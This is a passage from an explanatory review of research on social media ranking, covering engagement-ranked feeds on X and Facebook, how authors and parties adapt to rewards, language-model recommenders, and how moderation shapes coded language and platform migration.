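| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Only one of the main hypotheses failed: that readers of the ranked feed would feel happier and less angry. The researchers had expected this because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion measured, including both happiness and anger.

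Unlike the chronological feed, the ranked feed reordered posts from followed accounts and added posts from strangers, so the results measure the effect of Twitter's whole system rather than the scoring formula alone. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. But the findings held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, except that the small improvement in how people saw their own side did not appear among left-leaning users. When GPT-4 rated the tweets in place of the participants, the pattern was much the same.

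The last two rows of the table bear on whether ranking gives people what they want. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made users spend more time on the platform, yet participants rated the political tweets it chose as less welcome than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed. People may give survey answers that sound better, but an angry tweet can still hold the attention of someone who would rather not have seen it.

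Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer posts attacking Democrats and about as many attacking Republicans. The feed also did not significantly improve people's opinions of their opponents. This may be because the small pool of tweets, half of which engagement ranking had already picked, contained few civil posts by opponents.

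### Replies and the values people say they hold

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap on X in September and October 2024. The study surveyed 715 Americans about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then examined which posts from accounts the participants followed were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

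They compared these patterns with rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 means one list reverses the other, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties. Users' values were negatively correlated with the values the feed favoured when it selected from those posts.

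| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead X's ranking system to show people posts they disagree with. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but they counted heavily in X's 2023 ranking weights. If a Democrat replies to a conservative's post to say why he is wrong, the system may therefore show her more posts like it, and she may reply to those too.

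That explanation fits the numbers but rests on few observations. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those reactions were replies, there were about 65 replies. They did not test the loop experimentally. In their replication, the feed's choices correlated slightly positively with Republicans' values (0.04) but still negatively with Democrats' (−0.20).

News reports also described the result more strongly than the measurements allow. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) used the word "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. But the researchers labelled posts by the values they expressed, not by anger, so a calm post praising tradition would count as misaligned for a user who puts tradition last. The feed favoured posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and played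 down posts expressing care for others.

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in a post that the finding was "no longer true", but he accepted much of the diagnosis. He said that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and that the company knew people who replied angrily were shown more of it. In July 2026, X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from a user's friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports any data behind that figure, and Engadget's writer saw no improvement in their own feed. The change makes sense, since it favours conversations between friends over arguments with strangers.

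### Whether the ranked feed changes political views

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt after each tweet, so their study can't show whether those feelings lasted. Finding out requires a longer experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds.

In a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

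*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the later experiment on X, which the researchers ran without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. X already let users choose between the feeds, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

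| | Meta, 2020: ranking off | X, 2023: ranking off | X, 2023: ranking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous feed | Ranked | Ranked | Chronological |
| Engagement | Fell | Small fall, possibly chance | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Views on policy and current events | No detectable change | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Party allegiance and dislike of the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

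Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

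Lack of data can't explain why switching ranking off had no such effect. About 3,760 participants began on the ranked feed, three times as many as began on the chronological one. The estimated effect of switching off was 0.02 standard deviations, and the reported uncertainty implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, which is outside that interval.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain this. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27% respectively. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. People who switched ranking on began to follow some of the accounts they saw there. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed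 on the chronological feed.

A ranked feed can affect what people see even after they stop using it. For example, a man who finds and follows a conservative activist in the ranked feed will still see the activist's posts if he later moves to the chronological feed, because that feed shows the accounts he follows. The researchers estimated that, by the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the other group.

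This would also explain the result on Meta's platforms, where users had been following accounts through a ranked feed for years before the experiment removed it. It is also consistent with an earlier experiment, in 2018, in which political polarization fell among people who temporarily left Facebook and so lost contact with the accounts they followed.

Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could affect both which feed people chose and how they responded to it. The researchers also did not randomly assign whom people followed. The conservative direction of the result may be specific to X in 2023, given its users and owner at the time.

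The experiment also can't show which framings influenced people, or whether angry posts did more than calm ones, because it compared entire feeds. Part of the shift was in which issues people thought most important, such as crime, immigration and inflation, which is closer to redirecting attention than to persuasion. The changes in views on Trump and Ukraine are better evidence of persuasion. Dislike of the other party, which angry posts might seem most likely to increase, did not detectably change. The tweets in Milli and colleagues' study did lower readers' opinions of their opponents, but this was measured only immediately after reading. Neither experiment could measure how ranking affects what authors write, since changing a few thousand people's feeds doesn't change the supply of posts.

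### When a language model does the ranking

Platforms have begun to use language models to choose posts, and X has started building its own model, Grok, into its recommender system. Such a model can judge a post from its text, before anyone has reacted to it. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested which posts three models would recommend. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people and repeatedly asked each model to recommend 10 from a pool of 100, varying the instructions and the information that came with the posts.

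The models were given only the text of each post, without clicks or likes, and they preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Under neutral instructions, the share of posts about news and social problems was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among those they did not choose. They also chose posts by authors on the political left and right more often than posts by authors in the centre. A bias towards negative and opinionated posts therefore does not require engagement data.

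These preferences were consistent but only weakly predicted any one choice. A post's topic accounted for 4.4% of the variation in what the models picked, its length for 2.9% and its positive or negative tone for 1.4%. Topic's share varied with the instructions, from 11.4% when the researchers asked for controversial posts to 1.0% when they asked for popular ones.

The models also used popularity when they could see it. When the researchers displayed likes and retweets, the average number of likes on the chosen posts rose from 2.8 to 7.8. Their authors' average follower count roughly doubled, to about 116,000, although a few very large accounts strongly affect that average. A language model that ranks a live feed and can see these counts would therefore add to the lead of posts that became popular early, as engagement ranking does.

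The models tended not to select conversational posts or posts that mentioned other users, whereas X's 2023 ranking formula strongly favoured posts likely to get replies. One of the three models was GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may choose differently.

### How well the PRIME account holds up

Of the four PRIME traits, emotion has the broadest evidence, though mostly for anger and negativity about politics. People share such posts more, Twitter's engagement ranking amplified them further, and language models favour negative posts even without engagement data. The evidence for the moral trait is a small advantage in sharing. The audits of ranking did not measure moral-emotional words separately, so it is unknown how much ranking adds to that advantage.

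The claim about in-groups needs the most revision. In Rathje and colleagues' data, posts that named the author's own side did not reliably get more engagement, while posts that named opponents had the largest gain. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, posts by political opponents became rarer. This suggests that people also prefer their own side's politics on reflection, and that engagement ranking does not merely exploit a reflex.

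X's ranked feed did not favour all kinds of prestige. It demoted news organisations, which have traditional prestige, and promoted posts that were already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed, although the chronological feed shows the newest posts first, and these have had less time to collect likes.

The effect sizes are hard to compare because studies of sharing report percentages per word, while Milli and colleagues report standard deviations. The replicator equation can still show how a small advantage could grow. Suppose two captions start with equal shares and one has an extra moral-emotional word that raises its fitness by 12%. After ten rounds, that caption would account for 76% of all copies. With the 67% advantage associated with naming an opponent, it would account for over 99%. Both calculations assume that the word itself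 causes the extra shares and that audiences don't tire of it. The correlations don't establish either assumption.

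## Do feeds change what people write?

A politician whose attack on a rival gets ten times her usual shares may write another attack. If enough authors respond this way, the messages available to everyone change.

### The argument about supply

Clementson makes this case in a commentary rather than a study with new data. He starts from the mixed results on feeds and attitudes, and takes them to show that persuasion varies across platforms, populations and moments. But both the Facebook and Instagram experiment and the later one on X asked whether a ranked feed changes the person viewing it, and he wants researchers to study its effect on the supply of messages too. The argument has four steps, with uneven support:

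1. **Engagement ranking rewards some kinds of message more than others.** Milli and colleagues' comparison of ranked and chronological feeds supports this directly, at least for Twitter in 2023.
2. **People who post learn from the rewards.** Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, found direct evidence of this, though the effect was small.
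3. **Their learning gradually changes the whole supply of messages.** The evidence here is thinner, and much of it consists of what publishers and political parties told Facebook.
4. **The new supply can do serious harm even if experiments find little short-term persuasion.** This is mostly an inference.

Both groups in the 2020 Facebook experiment read posts by authors who had spent years writing for the ranked feed. The result is therefore equally compatible with ranking having a large effect on what authors write and with it having no effect.

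If feeds change what people write, we also need to explain how that change causes harm. If one angry post doesn't change a reader's opinion, fifty may not either. The change could still matter in other ways, each of which needs its own evidence: political parties may adopt different policies to suit the new mix of posts, readers may overestimate how angry everyone else is, or accurate posts may become harder to find.

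### Do likes teach outrage?

Brady and colleagues collected the tweet histories of 7,331 people, 12.7 million tweets in total. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, along with blame or a wish to punish.

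They then checked whether extra likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the user's next day of tweeting. People tend to tweet more of everything when they get more feedback, so they adjusted for feedback on other tweets. They also adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week.

When people got twice their usual likes and shares for an outraged tweet (10 instead of 5, in the researchers' example), they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. That is about one extra outraged tweet for every 40 they would have written anyway. The effect was larger for people with a shorter history of tweeting, perhaps because long-standing users had already learned what their followers liked. The effect on negative language in general was weaker than the effect on outrage among the political users, and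 undetectable among the others.

People in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own politics, and responded less to likes. Perhaps their feeds had already shown them what others approved of. But as Brady and colleagues point out, people who express a lot of outrage may choose to follow more extreme accounts.

Tweet histories can't establish that likes cause outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed and then chose 30 times which of two real political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral. They had an incentive to collect likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes on average, participants chose them more and more often.

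In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets than for outraged ones, and they learned to post neutral tweets. Outrage therefore has an advantage only where audiences or ranking systems reward it more. The participants were trying to earn likes with tweets that other people had written. The experiments therefore show that people can learn from likes what to post, but they are weaker evidence of how strongly likes affect somebody who posts because they care about the subject.

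### Rewarded authors also post more

The supply of posts can change even if every author keeps the same style. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter raised the relevance scores of tweets by a randomly chosen group of users, so more people saw those tweets and reacted to them. Non-experimental data would be misleading, because active, skilful authors get more engagement anyway.

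On average, one extra reaction led an author to spend about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. Among the most responsive 1% of users, the increase was over two minutes, roughly 19 times the median. Extra engagement also led people to write more tweets. A larger reward seems to produce a larger response. Srinivasan (2023) found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after one of their posts went viral.

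These results concern how much people post, but a change in volume alone can change the overall mix of posts. Suppose 100 people each post once a day, and ten of them are always angry. Angry posts make up 10% of the total. If those ten go viral and start posting twice a day, the share rises to 20 out of 110, or 18%, although nobody has become angrier.

A feed can change the mix of posts through sorting, in which some authors post more, join or leave, or through learning, in which the same author starts to write differently. The two call for different remedies. To undo learning, a platform would have to change what it rewards and wait for authors to notice, while sorting might continue even if no author paid attention to likes.

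### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

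The company measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system:

| Reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare, or reply saying whether one will attend an event | 30 |

A substantial comment was worth 30 likes, before further multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A post that started an argument could therefore easily outscore one that people just enjoyed.

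In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure from its feed ranking to make bad content. A BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its videos and its articles about animals had trouble reaching people. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

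Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they tried to avoid them, but in the end "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints. In an extract in CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more*, parties also reported that the change was leading them into more extreme policy positions.

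These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that wanted to attack its opponents anyway would find it convenient to blame Facebook. A Washington Post investigation, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the Polish complaints with an analysis of parties' posts by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. Before 2018, a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. So the rewards seem to have changed as the parties described.

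The parties' posts did not follow the rewards so neatly. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, the year it lost the election and three years before the ranking change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. But Batorski looked only at official pages, and Law and Justice's main account did not carry the attacks on LGBT "ideology" that featured in its campaigns. The party may have kept its main page polite while others attacked elsewhere.

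The far-right Confederation party was happy with the feed and had more followers than any other Polish party, despite having only 11 seats in parliament. It formed in late 2018, so it had no earlier style to abandon. The head of its social media team thought the party was simply good at emotional messages. A new party whose style already suits the ranking formula is an example of sorting, and it may change the tone of a country's politics as much as an old party that adopts a new style.

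Rewards can also shift between parties even when their posting changes little. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democratic pages posted more often. The researchers could not confirm the cause without access to the algorithm.

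Facebook later reversed parts of the formula. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting posts on civic and health topics for being likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, after tests showed that removing this boost reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted extending the change more widely if it reduced engagement. By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry emoji from five to zero. In public, the company answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but the parties had made the narrower complaint that the feed rewarded attacks.

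### When nobody can afford to stop

The Spanish parties described a familiar trap when they spoke of using what works. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses it as a game between creators who compete for an audience on a platform that ranks by engagement. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, and tricks take relatively little effort. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator can gain by changing only their own choice.

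A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two people make videos for the same audience. The one whose video ranks higher gets views worth 10, and each gets 5 if they tie. Each can research the subject properly, add a misleading thumbnail, do both or do neither.

| Choice | Cost | Engagement | Quality | Profit if the rival does the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
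| Thumbnail | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Research | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the platform ranks by engagement and both people only do research, earning 2 each. Either can add a thumbnail, take all the views and earn 6. The other then has to do the same, and both end up earning 1. Neither can now drop the thumbnail, because that person would lose all the views and still pay for the research. The two thumbnails cancel out, so they mislead the audience without bringing either person more views.

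If the platform ranked by quality instead, adding a thumbnail would only reduce a creator's payoff by 1, so both would do only the research and earn 2. *Clickbait vs. Quality* proves a similar result in a more general model. Engagement ranking maximizes engagement for a fixed set of posts, but once creators adapt to it, it can perform worse at equilibrium than other methods, such as ranking by quality.

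The model assumes that creators can see clearly what works and have little reason to care about anything except winning the audience. This describes a content farm better than a party with principles or a woman posting pictures for her sister. The alternative also assumes that the platform can measure quality. In practice, the platform has to use a proxy, and authors can start writing for that instead.

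### Twenty rounds of writing for a language model

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated authors doing this when the ranker is a language model. They used product descriptions, web pages, news and other documents from six domains. For each domain they took 20 queries with 5 to 10 candidate documents each, and repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

1. A language model ranks the documents for each query.
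2. A statistical model compares the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picks the five that best distinguish the winners.
3. A second language model rewrites some of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. About 29% of the losers take part in each round. The instructions tell the model to keep the facts and invent nothing.

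A third language model scored the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness every five rounds. Its scores correlated moderately (0.58) with those of human raters.

The simulation made the documents move towards the winners' features. To test whether resembling a winner remained a sign of quality, the researchers measured the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winners and its quality score. The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. For web pages, it was already weak at 0.202 and fell to 0.095.

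Quality hardly changed in several domains and rose for retail products. The documents did not become much more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization". Average similarity between retail documents fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.720. But in every domain, the top documents became easier to recognise from the 25 features.

The researchers ran two controls. In one, they repeated the ranking without changing the documents, and similarity between documents stayed the same. In the other, they rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features to test whether rewriting alone weakened the link with quality.

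| Domain | Change in correlation, winners' features | Change in correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The larger falls in the middle column suggest that copying winners has an effect beyond that of rewriting alone. But the comparison for debate is weaker than it looks, because the correlation started at 0.104 with the winners' features and at only 0.009 with random ones, which left almost no correlation to lose. The control also used only three runs per domain.

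CHASE can't forecast what will happen on a social media platform. Its ranker orders documents by how well they answer a query, so the simulation has no likes, shares or readers who get bored. The ranker never changes, whereas platforms retrain their models and adjust their weights. Simulated authors receive an unusually clear account of what won, and they don't anticipate what their rivals will do. Gao and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the 20 rounds they ran.

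The simulation does isolate the effect of learning, because no author joins, leaves or publishes more. It shows that when authors copy the winners, winning can become a less reliable sign of quality, even if the authors' own work gets no worse.

### Telling learning from sorting

On real platforms, learning and sorting happen together, and outside events complicate both. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its ranking a few months into that period. The political conflict could have increased hostility on its own, so separating its effect from that of the ranking change would require more data.

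The best starting point would be a record of the same authors' posts before and after a ranking change. The Price equation then separates sorting from changes within authors, with authors taking the place of captions. Suppose that a country has two parties:

| Party | Posts before | Negative before | Posts after | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20% | 50 | 30% |
| B | 50 | 60% | 100 | 60% |

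Negative posts rise from 40% of the total to 50%. If both parties had kept their old tone, party B's extra posts alone would have raised the share to 46.7%. Sorting therefore accounts for 6.7 of the 10 percentage points, and party A's change of tone for the other 3.3. A new party such as Confederation would count towards sorting, since it has no posts from before the change.

Party A may have changed its tone because of the feed or because of the news. Its press releases and speeches would help show which. If they turned negative at the same time as its Facebook posts, events or a new strategy are more likely causes than ranking. If only the Facebook posts changed, and changed most for parties whose attacks had gained the most reach, it is more plausible that parties learned from the feed. Researchers could also check whether posts became less angry after Facebook cut the weight of the angry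 emoji to zero, as they should have if authors had learned from it. Researchers would need Facebook's help with much of this because the number of people who saw each post is not public.

In the experiment that Mummalaneni and colleagues analysed, Twitter boosted all of an author's tweets, so the extra likes didn't show authors which tone earned more likes. For a more direct test, a platform could boost only the calm political posts of a randomly chosen group of authors, and boost the same number of other authors' posts regardless of tone. If the first group then wrote more calmly than the second, they would have learned to do so from the feed.

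## How do messages survive resistance?

Authors can learn from failure as well as from likes. A post may fail because readers don't believe it, someone publicly corrects it, moderators delete it, or the platform removes the account that posted it. Each kind of resistance stops some variants of a message more often than others, so resistance is a form of selection.

### What each kind of resistance stops

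The rumour about the swimming pool could meet all four.

| Resistance | Stops most easily | Tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' doubt and counter-argument | "The pool is finished", if readers have just seen the council repairing it | Claims that fit what readers already think of the council |
| Public correction | "The pool closes in June", which a council statement can contradict | The photograph captioned "Last summer?", which asserts nothing |
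| Platform moderation | Posts that plainly break a written rule, such as threats against councillors | Hints and code words that only some readers understand |
| Detection of fake accounts | Accounts under false names that behave alike, whatever they post | Copies that real neighbours have already made |

Corrections affect people who see them. *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* cites earlier research in which labels made misinformation less credible and fact-checks made false beliefs less persistent. But corrections also have to keep up with misinformation, and *COVID-19 Vaccine Fact-Checking Posts on Facebook* found that fact-checks made up a steadily smaller share of vaccine posts as the pandemic went on. Other vaccine posts may have increased faster, or there may have been less to correct.

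An operator whose fake accounts are removed can try again. The Russian operation Doppelganger, for example, changed its methods when platforms acted against it.

### How a filter can favour the weaker variant

Suppose that each copy of a plainly worded post leads to 3.0 new copies in the next round. A coded version leads to only 1.6, because many readers miss its meaning. The platform then starts deleting 80% of new plain copies and 20% of new coded ones before anybody sees them:

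plain: 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6

coded: 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28

The plain version now shrinks in every round while the coded one grows. If both start with 100 copies, this is the position after five rounds:

| | Plain copies | Coded copies | Coded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 24,300 | 1,049 | 4% |
| Moderation | 8 | 344 | 98% |

Moderation cut the total from about 25,300 copies to about 350, and even the coded version has fewer copies than it would have had without moderation. But almost all the surviving posts contain code words, so someone who looked only at those posts might conclude that moderation had backfired. If each coded copy leads to 1.28 new copies in the next round, the coded version will reach about 13,900 copies after twenty rounds, unless it runs out of readers.

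A variant dies out when each copy leads to fewer than one surviving copy, so the platform has to delete more than 1 − 1/fitness of the new copies. The threshold is 67% for the plain version and 37.5% for the coded one. A stronger filter that catches 95% of plain copies does not affect the coded version. A broader filter that also catches 40% of coded copies lowers the coded version's fitness to 0.96, and both versions disappear.

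Authors may respond with a more obscure code, but fewer readers will understand it. If each copy leads to an average of only 0.9 new ones, the code will die out even if no moderator ever recognises it. A platform can therefore succeed without catching every code, as long as the codes it misses are too obscure to keep spreading.

Broader filters also delete more harmless posts. If 1,000 of a million posts are coded, a filter that wrongly deletes 1% of the rest removes nearly 10,000 harmless posts. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 114 anti-vaccine pages and 102 pro-vaccine pages. By February 2022, 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 12 of the pro-vaccine pages were gone.

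Language models may ease this trade-off. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that use context to interpret changing code words and slang. In the company's early tests, one system caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If that holds for other kinds of content, a filter can become both broader and more accurate.

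### Coded language after a ban

In 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that people almost stopped using the moderated tags but replaced 17 of them with hundreds of altered versions. Posts with the new tags drew 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags.

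Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, analysed 2.4 million of these posts from 2011 to 2014. They counted how many characters differed between each altered tag and its original. After the ban, the share of posts with an altered tag rose by 13 percentage points, and the alterations became larger over time. They found no significant change on Twitter, which had no such ban. This supports the idea that the ban caused the change, although the comparison uses only about 4,000 tweets, with three months of data from before the ban.

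Individual members used altered tags less the longer they stayed, while newcomers kept arriving with more heavily altered ones. The shift toward more extreme tags therefore looks more like a change in membership than members learning. But Stewart and colleagues point out that some of the newcomers may have been banned members with new accounts, who had learned from being banned.

Much of the 15–30% advantage in likes may reflect who used the altered tags. When the researchers compared posts by the same person, altering a tag made no detectable difference in itself, and larger alterations went with only slightly more likes. The researchers also didn't measure how often Instagram blocked each version. The most heavily altered tags may have spread because they escaped moderation, or because they showed commitment to the group.

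### When a community moves

A ban on a whole community may drive it to a platform with weaker rules. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They compared the 120 days before Reddit's action with the 120 days after.

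Daily posts fell by about 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The average member posted more than before, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the sites and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active. Their own posting typically fell, by roughly 40% in the Trump community and 30% in the incel community, which suggests that Reddit had not stirred up a dedicated core.

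The Trump community became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

These figures cover only the new sites. Earlier research found that people who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans used much less hate speech, and *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) cites a similar fall in language that marks group membership. But some people keep using both platforms and, according to *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022), can carry more radical material back to the original one.

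Facebook's vaccine policy had a less encouraging result. It reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts without clearly reducing demand for them. Broniatowski and colleagues used data from before November 2020 to forecast what would have happened without the policy. Anti-vaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than forecast, and anti-vaccine groups had 68% fewer. Engagement with the remaining posts did not detectably fall on pages, and in groups it was 33% above the forecast, though pro-vaccine groups showed a similar pattern. Links to alternative platforms roughly tripled. Their simulation fitted the data best when it assumed that people who lost one source moved to another.

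### From facts to values

Authors can also change the argument instead of the wording or the platform. Moral reframing supports the same position by appealing to values the audience already holds. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer tested it in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). When they presented pollution as a threat to purity, a value that matters more to conservatives, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

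*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Of the participants asked to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to that side's values.

An effective framing may therefore exist and hardly ever be used, so a search through many variants could find it. But the participants answered soon after reading a single argument, and nobody argued back. The experiments did not measure how long the effect lasted or whether anyone would share the text, and people who prefer their own side's values may be reluctant to repost it.

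Opponents of vaccination shifted from arguments about facts to arguments about values without an experimenter's help. *Facebook Pages, the "Disneyland" Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal* examined 204 pages between 2009 and 2019. Activity on pages that presented vaccine refusal as a civil liberty rose in January 2015, April 2016 and January 2019, while discussion of vaccine safety declined. David Broniatowski, who led the research, says in George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around 'Civil Liberties' Argument* that this framing lets opponents "sidestep the science". Fact-checking a claim about side effects can't settle whether parents should be free to refuse vaccines.

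This framing was already growing years before Facebook began deleting false claims about Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, so those removals didn't create it. Later moderation may still have helped it. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied more than 400 million tweets in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and from March 2021 it suspended accounts that repeatedly broke the rules. After the suspensions began, every vaccine-sceptical community discussed civil liberties, morality and politics more than comparable pro-vaccine communities did.

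Sceptical communities also grew more prominent, producing about 25% of the vaccine tweets in the sample before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their retweets per follower rose about two and a half times. The best-known American sceptics posted less than the researchers had forecast, but less prominent communities, including groups of sceptical doctors, posted much more.

Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the policies failed to reduce misinformation in the long run, but they do not claim that the policies caused the increase. They think it implausible that another event hid the policies' success, because it would have had to begin at the same time, affect mainly sceptics and last for two years. The vaccine rollout comes close to fitting that description, since it began in the same month as the removals and gave people who opposed vaccines much more to post about. Sceptics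 might have posted even more without Twitter's policies.

### When opponents spread the message

Resistance to a message can also lead people to share it more. In *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander compares controversial messages to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that lives in both cats and rats. It gets from rats back into cats by making infected rats easier to catch. A message can likewise pass back and forth between two hostile groups, in a form that suits each. Supporters share it because they agree with it, opponents share it to condemn it, and the condemnation gives supporters a reason to post again.

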